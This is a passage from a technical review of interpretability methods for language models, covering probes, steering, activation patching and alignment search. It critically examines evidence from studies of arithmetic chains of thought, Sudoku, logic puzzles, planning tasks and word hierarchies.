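w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Σ_W is the covariance within each class. A moderate λ gives a direction that separates the classes well by discounting noisy coordinates, and a very large λ gives the plain difference of means. They scored each direction as a probe and as a steering vector in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, about 44% of the way through the layers. To make the comparison fair, they set the steering strengths so that all directions disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

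The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But when used to steer the model towards truthful answers, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. In tests at ten depths, directions closer to the difference of means steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A researcher who sees little effect when steering with a probe's weights may therefore have chosen the wrong direction for a property that the model does use.

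A null result can also mislead when the measured behaviour could have changed in only one direction. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, yet small pushes along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials in which the model faced a rival. The model also gave no truthful answers without steering, so the experiment could have detected an increase but not a decrease. A better test starts from a behaviour that can change in both directions.

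### Changing a probe's verdict

It is easy to change what a probe predicts. For a linear probe, subtracting

((w·h + b)/‖w‖²) w

moves the hidden state exactly onto the boundary between the classes, and a slightly larger step flips the verdict. This works for every linear probe, including one that reads the useless gender neuron. It is evidence about the model only if the model's answer changes too, as it did when Li and colleagues edited the Othello board.

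*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests whether the features that a probe relies on also affect the model's behaviour. It splits a true/false probe for Gemma 2 9B into features from a sparse autoencoder, then ranks the features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to them. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Deleting features that ranked highly on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Deleting the same number of features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe flipped 6% and mainly changed the probe's prediction, while deleting random features flipped 1%. Combining the probe's weights with data on how the features activate identified many more of the features that the model used, which fits Haufe and colleagues' argument that weights alone are not enough.

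Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, checked whether common edits do what researchers intend. They used BERT, a 12-layer model, on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy" and not with "keys". The edits targeted the number (singular or plural) of the subject. Separate validation probes, trained on different sentences, then measured two things:

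completeness = 1 − distance(prediction after the edit, intended prediction)

preservation = 1 − distance(prediction before, prediction after)/largest possible distance

Completeness measures how fully an edit changes or removes the subject's number, and preservation measures how well it leaves the other noun's number unchanged. (Canby and colleagues call preservation "selectivity", but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of that name.) For removal, the intended prediction is 50–50, and they rescale the distance from it so that the score still runs from 0 to 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and preservation, so an edit that does nothing scores badly even though it preserves everything.

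| Edit at the last layer | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: linear, switches singular and plural | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: nonlinear, switches singular and plural | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP: linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE: linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep also had the largest effect on BERT itself, making it choose the wrong verb form almost every time in most settings. The removal methods score poorly partly because of how the study measures completeness. No real sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the validation probes were not trained on such a state, and their predictions for it may mean little. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for a newer method on Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M, but that result also relies on validation probes.

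Nonlinear edits were the most reliable method at layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable at layers 10 to 12. If researchers apply one kind of edit at every layer and its effect peaks at a particular layer, that layer may be where the edit works best rather than where the model uses the property.

### Copying hidden states between runs

Activation patching copies a hidden state from a run on a source prompt into a run on a base prompt. Sharma and colleagues used it to trace facts in Mamba. It needs no probe or chosen direction. It also inserts a state that the model produced, whereas removing a direction or steering along it may create a state unlike any the model normally produces.

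Patching transfers every difference between the two states, so if the prompts are two unrelated Sudoku grids, any of dozens of cells could have changed the answer. The two prompts should therefore differ as little as possible. A good control uses a source prompt that differs in other ways but has the same value of the property. Patching from it should leave the answer unchanged. A failed patch is also ambiguous, because the model may hold a second copy of the information at another token.

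An interchange intervention is more precise. It swaps only the part of the state that supposedly holds one variable, then compares the result with the prediction of a causal model, an explicit algorithm that the network might be following. For example, adding 27 and 64 carries a 1 into the tens column and gives 91, while adding 18 and 11 carries nothing. If a researcher copies only the carry from the second problem into the first, the algorithm predicts that the answer to 27 + 64 will become 81. In the zorp example, the researcher could swap Milo's class, and the algorithm would predict that Milo gets the other class's kind of tail.

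The usual way to find the right part of the state is distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues developed. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, defines it in terms of a matrix R with k perpendicular columns of length 1, which span a k-dimensional subspace. The intervention is

h′ = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The intervention replaces the part of the base state inside the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts R to make the algorithm's predicted answer as likely as possible. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs for which the model's answer matches the prediction. Random subspaces of the same size are the minimum control here as well, and swapping the leading principal components is a stricter one.

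### When a learned subspace misleads

The training in distributed alignment search rewards any subspace that produces the desired answer, including one that creates a connection the model never uses. Makelov and colleagues, whose argument Sutter and colleagues summarise, described how this can happen. Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length 1. The hidden states for the two values of the property differ along a, but later layers ignore a. Moving along b changes the output, but the states do not normally differ along b. Now swap the component along v = (a + b)/√2. If the source and base states differ by δ along a, then

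h′ − h_base = (v·δa)v = (δ/2)a + (δ/2)b

Half of the difference has moved into b, and the output changes. Swapping a alone would have no effect because later layers ignore it, nor would swapping b alone, because the two states have the same value there. Testing a and b separately can therefore expose the illusion.

Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention can be valid even if it uses directions that later layers ignore. A feature that the model uses may lie partly along such a direction. If the part of v that drives the output also varies with the property in ordinary runs, v may be a real feature of the model. If that part stays constant until the researcher intervenes, the intervention has created the effect.

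*Parasite Features* shows that the problem is wider. Some researchers allow any invertible linear map in place of the perpendicular columns of R. Swapping one coordinate under such a map gives

h′ = h_base + u(w·(h_source − h_base)), with w·u = 1

The intervention can now read along w and write along a different direction u. If one direction separates the two classes and another reliably steers the output, training the intervention can connect the two directions even if the model never connects them in its own computation.

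To demonstrate this, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on Pythia-1b to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, so we would not expect a competent model to follow it, yet the swaps had a strong effect.

Their other case is the carry in two-digit addition, which researchers might well expect to find. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but earlier attempts to swap the carry using perpendicular directions had failed. A slightly more flexible map succeeded and worked best at layer 20 of 32, a depth fraction of 0.63. A researcher looking only at the accuracy would have placed the carry in the middle third of the model.

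The team then plotted the model's answers as they moved the hidden state around the two-dimensional subspace. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving along the perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by ten. Further tests linked the carry to adding numbers other than ten, which no sensible algorithm for addition would do. Deleting the subspace lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average. The drop is far smaller than one would expect from losing a carry that many sums need. Models can sometimes compensate for a deleted component, so this alone does not prove that the subspace is unused.

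These results suggest that a useful control for puzzles and ontologies is to train the same kind of map on a rule that the model cannot be following. If that map also reaches high interchange accuracy, then high accuracy on the real rule is little evidence that the model follows it.

### Nonlinear maps can fit almost anything

A linear map may miss a variable that the model stores nonlinearly, but allowing unrestricted maps makes the test uninformative. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to any network that solves it by some invertible map. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different hidden states and that, at each layer, every possible output can be produced by some hidden state. A flexible enough map can then send each swapped combination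 of values to a state that gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but the experiments suggest that it can also be learned from data. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". Nonlinear maps at the middle layer reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had not learned the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained model with 410 million parameters.

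An untrained network is therefore as important a control here as it is for probes. If a nonlinear map succeeds at the middle layer of a network with random weights, it has not located a variable that the network computes. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this problem only by assuming that the model stores its variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known examples of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, so the assumption is reasonable but unproven for puzzles.

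### An arithmetic puzzle before and during the chain of thought

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) combines probes with patching to find when a model works out the answer to a small puzzle. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After three worked examples, the model writes a chain of thought that restates both equations and then gives B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5 and A = 6. Every value is a single digit. The nine models tested have 3 to 34 billion parameters, and they solved nearly all the problems, except that the smallest did less well on the harder ones.

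The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every token and layer, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. Before the chain began, the best probes for B were right 28.9% to 67.4% of the time, depending on the model, and the best probes for A only 17.8% to 26.0%. Five of the nine models scored exactly 17.8% for A, which suggests those probes always predicted the most common digit. During the chain, probes for both variables reached at least 93%. Much of that accuracy is expected, because once the model has written "B = 5", a probe only has to recognise the 5. But accuracy rose a few tokens before each value appeared in the text, which recognising a written digit cannot explain.

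An earlier version of the study, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, had reached a different conclusion with the same models and problems. These are the best probe accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B before the chain begins:

| Value | Earlier version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| B, which takes one addition | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| A, which takes two additions | 54.7% | 17.9% |
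| C, an unneeded sum in a longer problem | 99.1% | 43.7% |

The earlier version concluded that models solve one-step problems before the chain begins, including problems they do not need. The later version concludes that models compute values during the chain and may skip those they do not need.

The most likely explanation is the split between training and test data. In the 2026 version, an expression such as 2 + 3 never appears in both, a condition not stated in the earlier version. Only 110 sums and differences of two digits have a single-digit result, so a training set of 10,000 problems would contain each one about 90 times. If each expression produces its own pattern in the hidden state, a linear probe with thousands of weights can learn the right value for all 110 patterns, even if the model has not done the arithmetic. This explanation is not in either version, and other training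 settings may also have changed. The result under the stricter split does not prove that B is absent, since 50.5% is well above chance, but a probe could reach that score by roughly estimating the sum from the sizes of the two digits.

In their patching experiments, Kudo and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on two problems with different answers, such as 6 and 7. They copied the hidden states for one equation, in one block of four layers, from the first run into the second. They kept the second problem's original chain of thought fixed, so the model generated only the token under test. Across 2,000 cases, copying states from the chain often changed the final answer to that of the first problem, but copying states from the problem statement had little effect.

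The model also relied on the most recent statement of each value. When it wrote the 5 in "B = 5", it depended on "2 + 3" in the chain and hardly at all on the same sum in the problem. When it wrote the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", it depended on "B = 5" and no longer on "2 + 3", so it was probably copying the result instead of adding again. Most of the other Qwen models behaved the same way, while in other model families the problem statement had a weak effect on B.

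In the earlier version, Kudo and colleagues changed the last digit of B's equation and patched the states of two tokens at the end of that equation, from layer 12 of 28 upwards. The final answer changed to match the patch in all 2,000 cases when the model wrote its own chain of thought, but never when they forced the original chain. Patching the tokens of the question "A = ?" also had no effect. States from before the chain can therefore determine the answer, but only through what the model writes next.

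Even the 100% result does not show that the model had already worked out B, because the patched tokens appear to include the changed digit. The model may have copied the new digit into its chain and done the addition there. A stronger test would use two problems in which B's equation has different digits but the same sum, such as 2 + 3 and 1 + 4, and check which effects of the patch disappear.

The patching supports the claim that, given a complete chain, the model takes its answer from the chain and not from a result it stored earlier. This is narrower than the 2026 version's conclusion that the chain faithfully reflects the model's computation. At the lowest layers, a hidden state is little more than the token's embedding, so patching the chain there resembles editing its text. The format also makes the model more likely to use the chain, because the chain restates both equations and attending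 to the original problem would add little.

Kudo and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-7B for only the final answer. It still solved 77.8% of the problems, so it can often do both additions without writing out the steps. They studied this format only with probes, and no probe exceeded their 90% threshold at any layer. Finding the layers that do the additions would require patching the model while it answers directly, with no chain of thought to copy from.

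## Puzzle states found by probes

Sudoku allows a cleaner test than the arithmetic puzzle, because a probe can read the model's hidden state before the model writes any step of the solution. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a small transformer to solve Sudoku and studied it with linear probes, patching and ablation.

The model has eight layers and 576-dimensional hidden states. Its design follows *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos, 2025), in which a transformer learned to guess and backtrack. Each placement token puts one digit in one cell, so there are 9 × 81 = 729 of them. Other tokens mark the end of the clues, the start of a guess, the end of a failed guess and the solution. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained the model on 2.7 million puzzles,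 each with a solution written by a program that fills forced cells first and guesses only when it is stuck. On 150,000 new puzzles, the model filled 98.4% of cells correctly and solved 97.5% of the grids.

All the main probes read the token that marks the end of the clues. They were trained on 5,120 puzzles and scored on another 1,280. With almost nine training puzzles per coordinate, a linear probe cannot fit arbitrary labels, so the problem that Cover's theorem describes does not affect these scores.

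### Three descriptions of one board

Kniazev and Fijalkow tried three probe targets:

| Probe target | Number of probes | Best score | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit in a cell | 81 | about 80% | layers 4 to 7 |
| Whether a digit could go in a cell | 729 | 100% | layers 4 to 6 |
| Whether a row, column or box contains a digit | 243 | 100% | middle layers, with no drop at layer 8 |

The two perfect scores are strict because a whole set of answers, such as all nine digits for a cell, has to be right at once.

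The second target follows from the third by simple addition. For a given digit and empty cell, let R be 1 if the cell's row already contains the digit and 0 otherwise, and define C and B in the same way for the column and the box. The digit is a candidate for the cell exactly when

R + C + B < ½

In the earlier Sudoku example, where the cell must be 5, the values are:

| Digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
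|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only 5 has a sum below ½. If the hidden state stores R, C and B along three directions, a linear probe can add them and compare the sum with ½.

These facts do not determine what each cell contains, so even a nonlinear probe could not reliably recover a cell's contents from them alone. Suppose the clues put a 5 at row 1, column 1 and at row 2, column 4, and a 6 at row 1, column 4 and at row 2, column 1. Swapping the 5s and 6s changes four cells but leaves the same digits in every row, column and box, so all 243 presence facts stay the same.

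The probe weights suggest that the model builds candidates from presence facts. If the weight vector for a candidate is the sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, one each for the row, column and box, then two cells' vectors for the same digit should have a cosine similarity of 1/3 when the cells share one of these groups, 2/3 when they share two, and 0 when they share none. At layer 6, Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33, 0.65 and −0.02. The other middle layers fit the pattern less closely.

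The 80% for cell contents may also come from presence facts. A linear probe can give each digit the score R + C + B and choose the highest. The digit in the cell always scores 3, so the probe can err only when another digit also scores 3. If a puzzle has 25 clues scattered at random, each other cell shows its digit with a probability of 24/80 = 0.3. In the solved grid, four of the eight other digits have a single copy that lies in both the cell's box and its row or column. Each of these needs only two clues to score 3, which has a probability of 0.3² = 0.09. The other four digits need three clues each, with a probability of 0.3³ = 0.027. The chance that no digit ties with the right one is therefore 0.91⁴ × 0.973⁴, or about 61%, and a probe that picks at random between tied digits would be right about 79% of the time. Kniazev and Fijalkow do not make this comparison, but it suggests that their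 cell probes may read nothing specific to individual cells.

Linear probes can score 100% on all three targets from the clue list alone, written as 729 zeros and ones, because a presence fact such as "row 1 contains a 5" is just the sum of nine entries. A perfect score for presence facts would therefore not be impressive by itself. In Othello, Garg could measure how much a probe improved on a list of disc placements, but in Sudoku the clue list leaves no room for improvement. The informative result is that by layer 4, the digits in each row, column and box are easy to read from the hidden state, but the digit in each cell is not.

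Cell contents may still be available elsewhere in the model. Each clue has its own token, and later tokens can attend to it, so the state at the end of the list doesn't have to contain every clue. A nonlinear probe might also recover more from that state than the linear probes did.

### The change at layer 4

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained each presence probe on one layer and tested it on the others. Probes from layers 1 to 3 failed on every later layer, while probes from layers 4 to 7 were nearly perfect anywhere in that range. The directions that encode presence therefore seem to become fixed at layer 4, a depth fraction of 0.50, and stay the same through layer 7.

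They interpret this as a sharp transition between layers that build the representation and layers that use it. The claim that the earlier layers build it is well supported for the token at the end of the clues. But attention has to bring the clues to this token from about 25 others, whose states have already passed through earlier layers. Part of the sorting into rows and columns could have happened at those tokens. Probing them would test this.

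The same directions also remain valid as the model solves the puzzle. When the original probes were applied to later tokens, the share of fully correct answers fell towards zero, while the AUROC stayed at about 1.0 for layers 4 to 7. The probes still rank present digits above absent ones, but their threshold was chosen for sparse boards and no longer works once nearly every digit is present in nearly every row.

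### Patching the presence directions

To test whether the model uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 boards at the end of the clues, along with the state one step later, when the model had placed digit d in a cell. They then changed the earlier state x₁ to match the later state x₂ along three probe directions:

x₁′ = x₁ + Σ (ŵ·x₂ − ŵ·x₁) ŵ

The sum runs over the directions ŵ, each of length 1, for "d is in this row", "d is in this column" and "d is in this box". If the model uses these facts, it should no longer place d in that cell. The table shows five of the eight layers, which the study numbers 0 to 7 here. A logit is a token's score before the model converts it into a probability. The logit for the correct placement averaged 16.8 before patching.

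| Layer | Mean fall in the placement's logit | Top choice changed | New top choice valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| 1 | 8.7 | 95.3% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 15.1 | 99.3% | 72.3% |
| 4 | 24.8 | 99.7% | 72.7% |
| 7 | 19.2 | 99.3% | 60.7% |

The largest fall, about 25 logits, is in the middle of the model and is much larger than needed to rule out the placement. However, the top choice changed almost as often at layer 0, long before the probes become accurate, so how often it changes is weak evidence of where the model solves the puzzle.

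The early effect also makes it less clear what the patch transfers. The later state comes from a token that has just placed d in the cell, while the earlier one comes from the marker at the end of the clues. This may be why the two states differ along the probe directions, and the patched model may simply avoid repeating a placement that appears to have just happened.

Kniazev and Fijalkow report no patches along random directions, and they acknowledge that this evidence rests on a single patching method. Two useful controls would be a patch of the same size in random directions and a patch for the same digit in a row, column and box that do not include the cell, which should not change the placement. Without such controls, the validity of the new top choice is hard to interpret, because many boards allow several placements and a slightly disturbed model could switch to its second choice.

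### Choosing a digit and choosing a cell

The study's ablations have better controls. Several attention heads in the middle layers focus on particular rows, columns or boxes. For three of these heads, one each in layers 4, 5 and 6, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the head's output with its average over 1,280 puzzles. The logits of illegal placements rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in the region that each head covers, and fell by 0.11 to 0.22 in a comparable region that it does not cover. Each head therefore helps to rule out digits that its region already contains.

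The last layer instead helps choose which cell to fill. Kniazev and Fijalkow studied cells with only one remaining candidate, known as naked singles. Just before the final MLP block, the correct digit already ranked first among the nine digits for its cell in 98.8% of about a million cases. Of the final block's 3,456 neurons, 91 each respond when one particular cell becomes a naked single, and every cell has at least one such neuron. An active neuron raises the logits of all nine digits for its cell by nearly the same amount, which promotes the cell without changing which digit ranks first.

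The researchers tested these neurons on 1,000 boards with two naked singles by fixing the neurons for one of the two cells at their average activation. The logit for the correct placement in that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell rose by only 0.7. So in this model, the middle layers largely determine which digit fits, and the last layer determines which cell the model fills next.

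Finding the right cell to fill may be harder than working out its value. Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, trained a similar model on solutions without guesses. It filled 94.2% of cells correctly, and 99.0% when a solver supplied the position of the next cell.

To test whether the model tracks candidates, Shah and colleagues asked it for the digit in each empty cell and took its k highest-ranked digits, where k was the true number of candidates. The overlap with the true candidates ranged from 93.2% on boards with 35 filled cells to 99.4% on boards with 75. The paper's abstract attributes this result to linear probing, but the experiment involved no trained probe. The figures come from the model's output, so they can't be used to tell which layers track the candidates. Supplying k also makes the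 task easier. On a nearly full board, k is often 1, so the test only checks whether the model can fill the cell.

### Knights and knaves

A study of a general language model seems to locate the solving of another kind of puzzle, knights and knaves, in the middle layers. Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Oliver says "Oliver is a knight or Ethan is a knave", and Ethan says "Oliver is a knight". If Oliver were a knave, Ethan's statement would be false, so Ethan would be a knave too. But that would make Oliver's statement true, and knaves can't tell the truth. So Oliver is a knight, which makes Ethan's statement true and Ethan a knight too.

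Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on knights-and-knaves puzzles with two to eight people, using only questions and final answers. They then gave the model a puzzle followed by a conclusion such as "Ethan is a knave", and trained a logistic regression probe at each layer to predict whether the conclusion was true. Probe accuracy rose with depth and was nearly perfect around layers 14 and 15 of 32, about 45% of the way through the model. For puzzles with more people, accuracy reached 85% at later layers. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was usually below 90%.

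These are training accuracies. For each puzzle size, the team fitted the probe to 200 true and 200 false conclusions and scored it on the same 400. The vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so by Cover's theorem a linear probe could perfectly fit almost any labelling of these 400 vectors. The examples are also not independent, since a puzzle with eight people yields 16 conclusions. If the team used all of them, the 400 conclusions came from only 25 puzzles.

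Scores can still fall below 100%, because a probe with a penalty on large weights or limited training time may not reach a perfect fit. The score then reflects how easily this fitting procedure separates the examples, which depends partly on how large the vectors are. Fine-tuning made true and false conclusions easier to separate, but this could have several causes. The untuned model solved almost none of the three-person puzzles, which shows how lenient the measure is.

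Xie and colleagues probed the output of each MLP block instead of the residual stream. This helps with localisation because their curve shows what each layer adds rather than what earlier layers added. Repeating the experiment with held-out puzzles would make the peak at layers 14 and 15 much more informative.

A second probe in the same study, which did use held-out puzzles, predicted whether the model would still solve a three-person puzzle after a small change to the puzzle's logic. The team treats solving the changed puzzle as a sign of reasoning rather than memorisation. The best layer reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for text features such as word counts and length. Higher layers did better than lower ones, so this evidence does not favour the middle layers.

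### Reasoning trees in attention weights

Most probes take hidden states as input, but attention weights can show which statements a model uses. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced MechanisticProbe, which is designed to recover a reasoning tree from these weights. The tree's leaves are the given statements, and the conclusions drawn from them are higher up.

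The method takes the attention from the end of the prompt to each statement and averages it over the heads in each layer. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training examples, then use these averages to predict which statements the answer depends on and how high each of those statements is in the tree. Hou and colleagues express each result as S, the share of the possible improvement over a randomly initialised model that is achieved, as Garg did for Othello. They measure performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. A value of S near 0 means that the trained model's attention is no more informative than the randomly initialised model's.

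They first fine-tuned GPT-2, which has 12 layers, to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. The tree has two levels: the k smallest numbers, and the answer among them. For values of k from 2 to 8, S ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 for finding the k smallest numbers and from 0.88 to 0.98 for picking the answer among them. Before fine-tuning, no score exceeded 0.26. The early layers were enough to identify the k smallest numbers, but the score for the answer became high only at layer 10, a depth fraction of 0.83.

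LLaMA 7B's scores followed a different pattern on ProofWriter, a set of problems that ask whether a conclusion follows from stated facts and rules. The score for relevant statements levelled off by layer 2, and the score for their order in the tree levelled off in the middle layers. But Hou and colleagues had first removed 13 of the 32 layers, keeping only as many as the model needed to maintain its accuracy. The middle layers are therefore those of a 19-layer model, and their boundaries do not match Panchal's. The problems also required at most one inference step.

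Word overlap could explain some of the early success. Trained models tend to attend to earlier uses of a word, so a question about a person will draw attention to statements about that person. A randomly initialised model has not learned to do this, so comparing against it does not remove the effect. Scores for relevant statements also fell with more distractors, from 0.45 with four statements to 0.09 with 24.

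Hou and colleagues ran a causal test only on GPT-2. Removing the 10% of heads most selective for a number's size sharply reduced accuracy, whereas removing 40% of the heads chosen for their focus on particular positions had little effect. For LLaMA, they report a correlation of 0.71 between accuracy and the score for ordering statements, but this correlation does not show that the model uses the tree.

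### Planning, board games and space

More recent work has looked for puzzle states in larger pretrained models. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on two planning problems. In one, Blocksworld, an arm moves blocks one at a time to build a given stack. The arm can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and no other block is on top of that block.

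For each of 166 test problems, the researchers stopped the model's plan at a random step, appended each possible next action in turn, and averaged the hidden states over that action's tokens. Linear probes trained to predict whether the action was valid reached an F1 score of about 1.0 by the middle layers and stayed there. Always predicting "invalid" would score zero, even though often more than 90% of the actions are invalid. However, the researchers split the examples at random, so actions from the same plan may be in both the training and test sets.

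Probes for individual facts about the blocks were perfect for "the arm is empty" and poor for "this block is on that one". The action's name explains the perfect score, because the probe predicts the state after the added action while reading that action's own tokens. The arm holds a block after "pick up" or "unstack" and is empty after "put down" or "stack", so the probe can give the right answer without any tracking of the blocks.

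An action's validity is harder to infer from its name, but the models' outputs did not always reflect it. Models trained on optimal plans ranked every valid action above every invalid one in only 4% to 19% of cases, even though the probes could distinguish them almost perfectly. This may not be a failure, since a model that imitates optimal plans can be expected to give legal but pointless moves a low probability. For a model trained on random moves, the validity probes still worked on problems with more blocks, but the model reached none of the goals. Emami and colleagues did not test whether any of their models used the information the probes detected.

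Probes can sometimes read a game state without fine-tuning the model. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) probed the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after reinforcement learning on a board game. Linear probes identified whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether a move was legal, with perfect scores both before and after training. With shuffled labels, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.50 and never exceeded 0.61, so probe capacity does not explain the result. The prompt may make these properties easy to extract. Since the main analysis covers only one layer, it cannot show whether the middle layers differ from the others in this respect.

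*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) provides causal evidence from spatial tasks. Patching in states that represented a different position shifted the model's answers towards the corresponding path, most strongly at layers 14 to 18. If the patching used Qwen2.5-7B, the 28-layer model in the paper's feature analysis, those layers have depth fractions of 0.50 to 0.64. Patching the last layers had little effect, as expected if the patched tokens came before the answer, because few attention layers remained to carry the change to the answer. Deleting the most important spatial features lowered accuracy by 29% on orientation tasks and 14.5% on following spatial instructions, while deleting non-spatial features had almost no effect.

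A single hidden state rarely holds enough information to solve a harder puzzle. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copying one hidden state from a run with a written solution into a run without a written solution recovered the answer for an average of 17% of states in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen's figure was 56% on true-or-false expressions but 7% on tracking seven objects as people swap them.

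### Mazes and chess

Models trained only on mazes also develop representations of the puzzle. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which linear probes recovered a maze's connections from the hidden state of a single token, and some attention heads followed paths between neighbouring cells. *One Model, Two Roles* (2026) intervened on attention in a transformer that reuses its layers and has two modules, one focused on nearby cells and the other with a wider view. Limiting the first module to its immediate surroundings cut the share of mazes solved to 1.6%, although the model still got many individual cells right. Blocking the module's access to those surroundings also nearly eliminated correct solutions.

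The depth at which a model forms a map can depend on its training. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) studied 12-layer transformers that track their position from a list of directions. The researchers erased the hidden states of all past directions at the input to one layer at a time. For one model, on loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they erased the states at an early layer and 100% when they did so at layer 8 or later, so by layer 8 the model had stored its position elsewhere. Models with different training relied on the direction tokens through all 12 layers.

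Chess probes have the same labelling problem as Othello probes. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) trains linear probes to read the board from the final layer at the end of each move. It gives a piece the same label whichever side is to move, whereas some earlier chess work labelled pieces relative to the player, so its probes may understate what the model represents. Because they read only the final layer, they also can't show where in the model the board first becomes readable.

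## Class hierarchies and inheritance found by probes

A Sudoku puzzle can be solved from the grid alone, but a model may have memorised much of a class hierarchy in training. A probe that detects a class link may therefore be detecting a memorised fact rather than an inference.

### More general and more specific words

A hypernym is a more general term, as "animal" is for "dog", and a hyponym is a more specific one, such as "beagle". Diera and Scherp took 1,000 hypernym pairs and 1,000 hyponym pairs from WordNet, a large database of English words and their relations, and added equal numbers of synonym, antonym and unrelated pairs. They put every pair into three neutral sentences, averaged the hidden states over each sentence, and trained logistic regression to choose among the five relations. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs.

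On Llama 3.1 8B, probe accuracy peaked at 0.75 for hypernyms and 0.84 for hyponyms, against 0.20 for random guessing. Depth made little difference. The averages over all 32 layers were 0.66 and 0.80, and the confidence intervals for the best layer were wide. Diera and Scherp place most of the signal in the middle layers, but they rely on the accuracy-weighted average layer, which is close to 0.5, the middle of the network, for almost any accuracy profile. Sentence wording mattered more than depth. On a sentence the probes had not seen in training, mean accuracy across layers and relations fell from 0.72 to 0.47, although the best layer still did well.

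These probes could also succeed without relating the two words. Broad terms such as "animal" and "furniture" share features that "beagle" and "armchair" lack. A probe that detects a narrow word followed by a broad one can predict "hypernym" regardless of whether the narrow thing belongs to the broad class. Holding out words from training does not prevent this, because an unseen word can also have the features of a broad term.

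A linear probe that receives two separately computed word states cannot avoid the problem. Its score for words x and y has the form a(x) + b(y) + c, so

score(dog, animal) + score(chair, furniture) = score(dog, furniture) + score(chair, animal)

If the two correct pairs both score above zero, at least one of the mismatched pairs must as well. The probe will therefore accept "a dog is furniture", "a chair is an animal", or both.

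In Diera and Scherp's sentences, the second word can attend to the first, so the model may have compared the two before the probe reads the result. The probes identified up to 93% of unrelated pairs, but a random pair such as "dog" and "table" seldom combines a narrow word with a broad class, so this is weak evidence that the probes detect how the two words are related. Pairs such as "dog" and "furniture" would be more informative.

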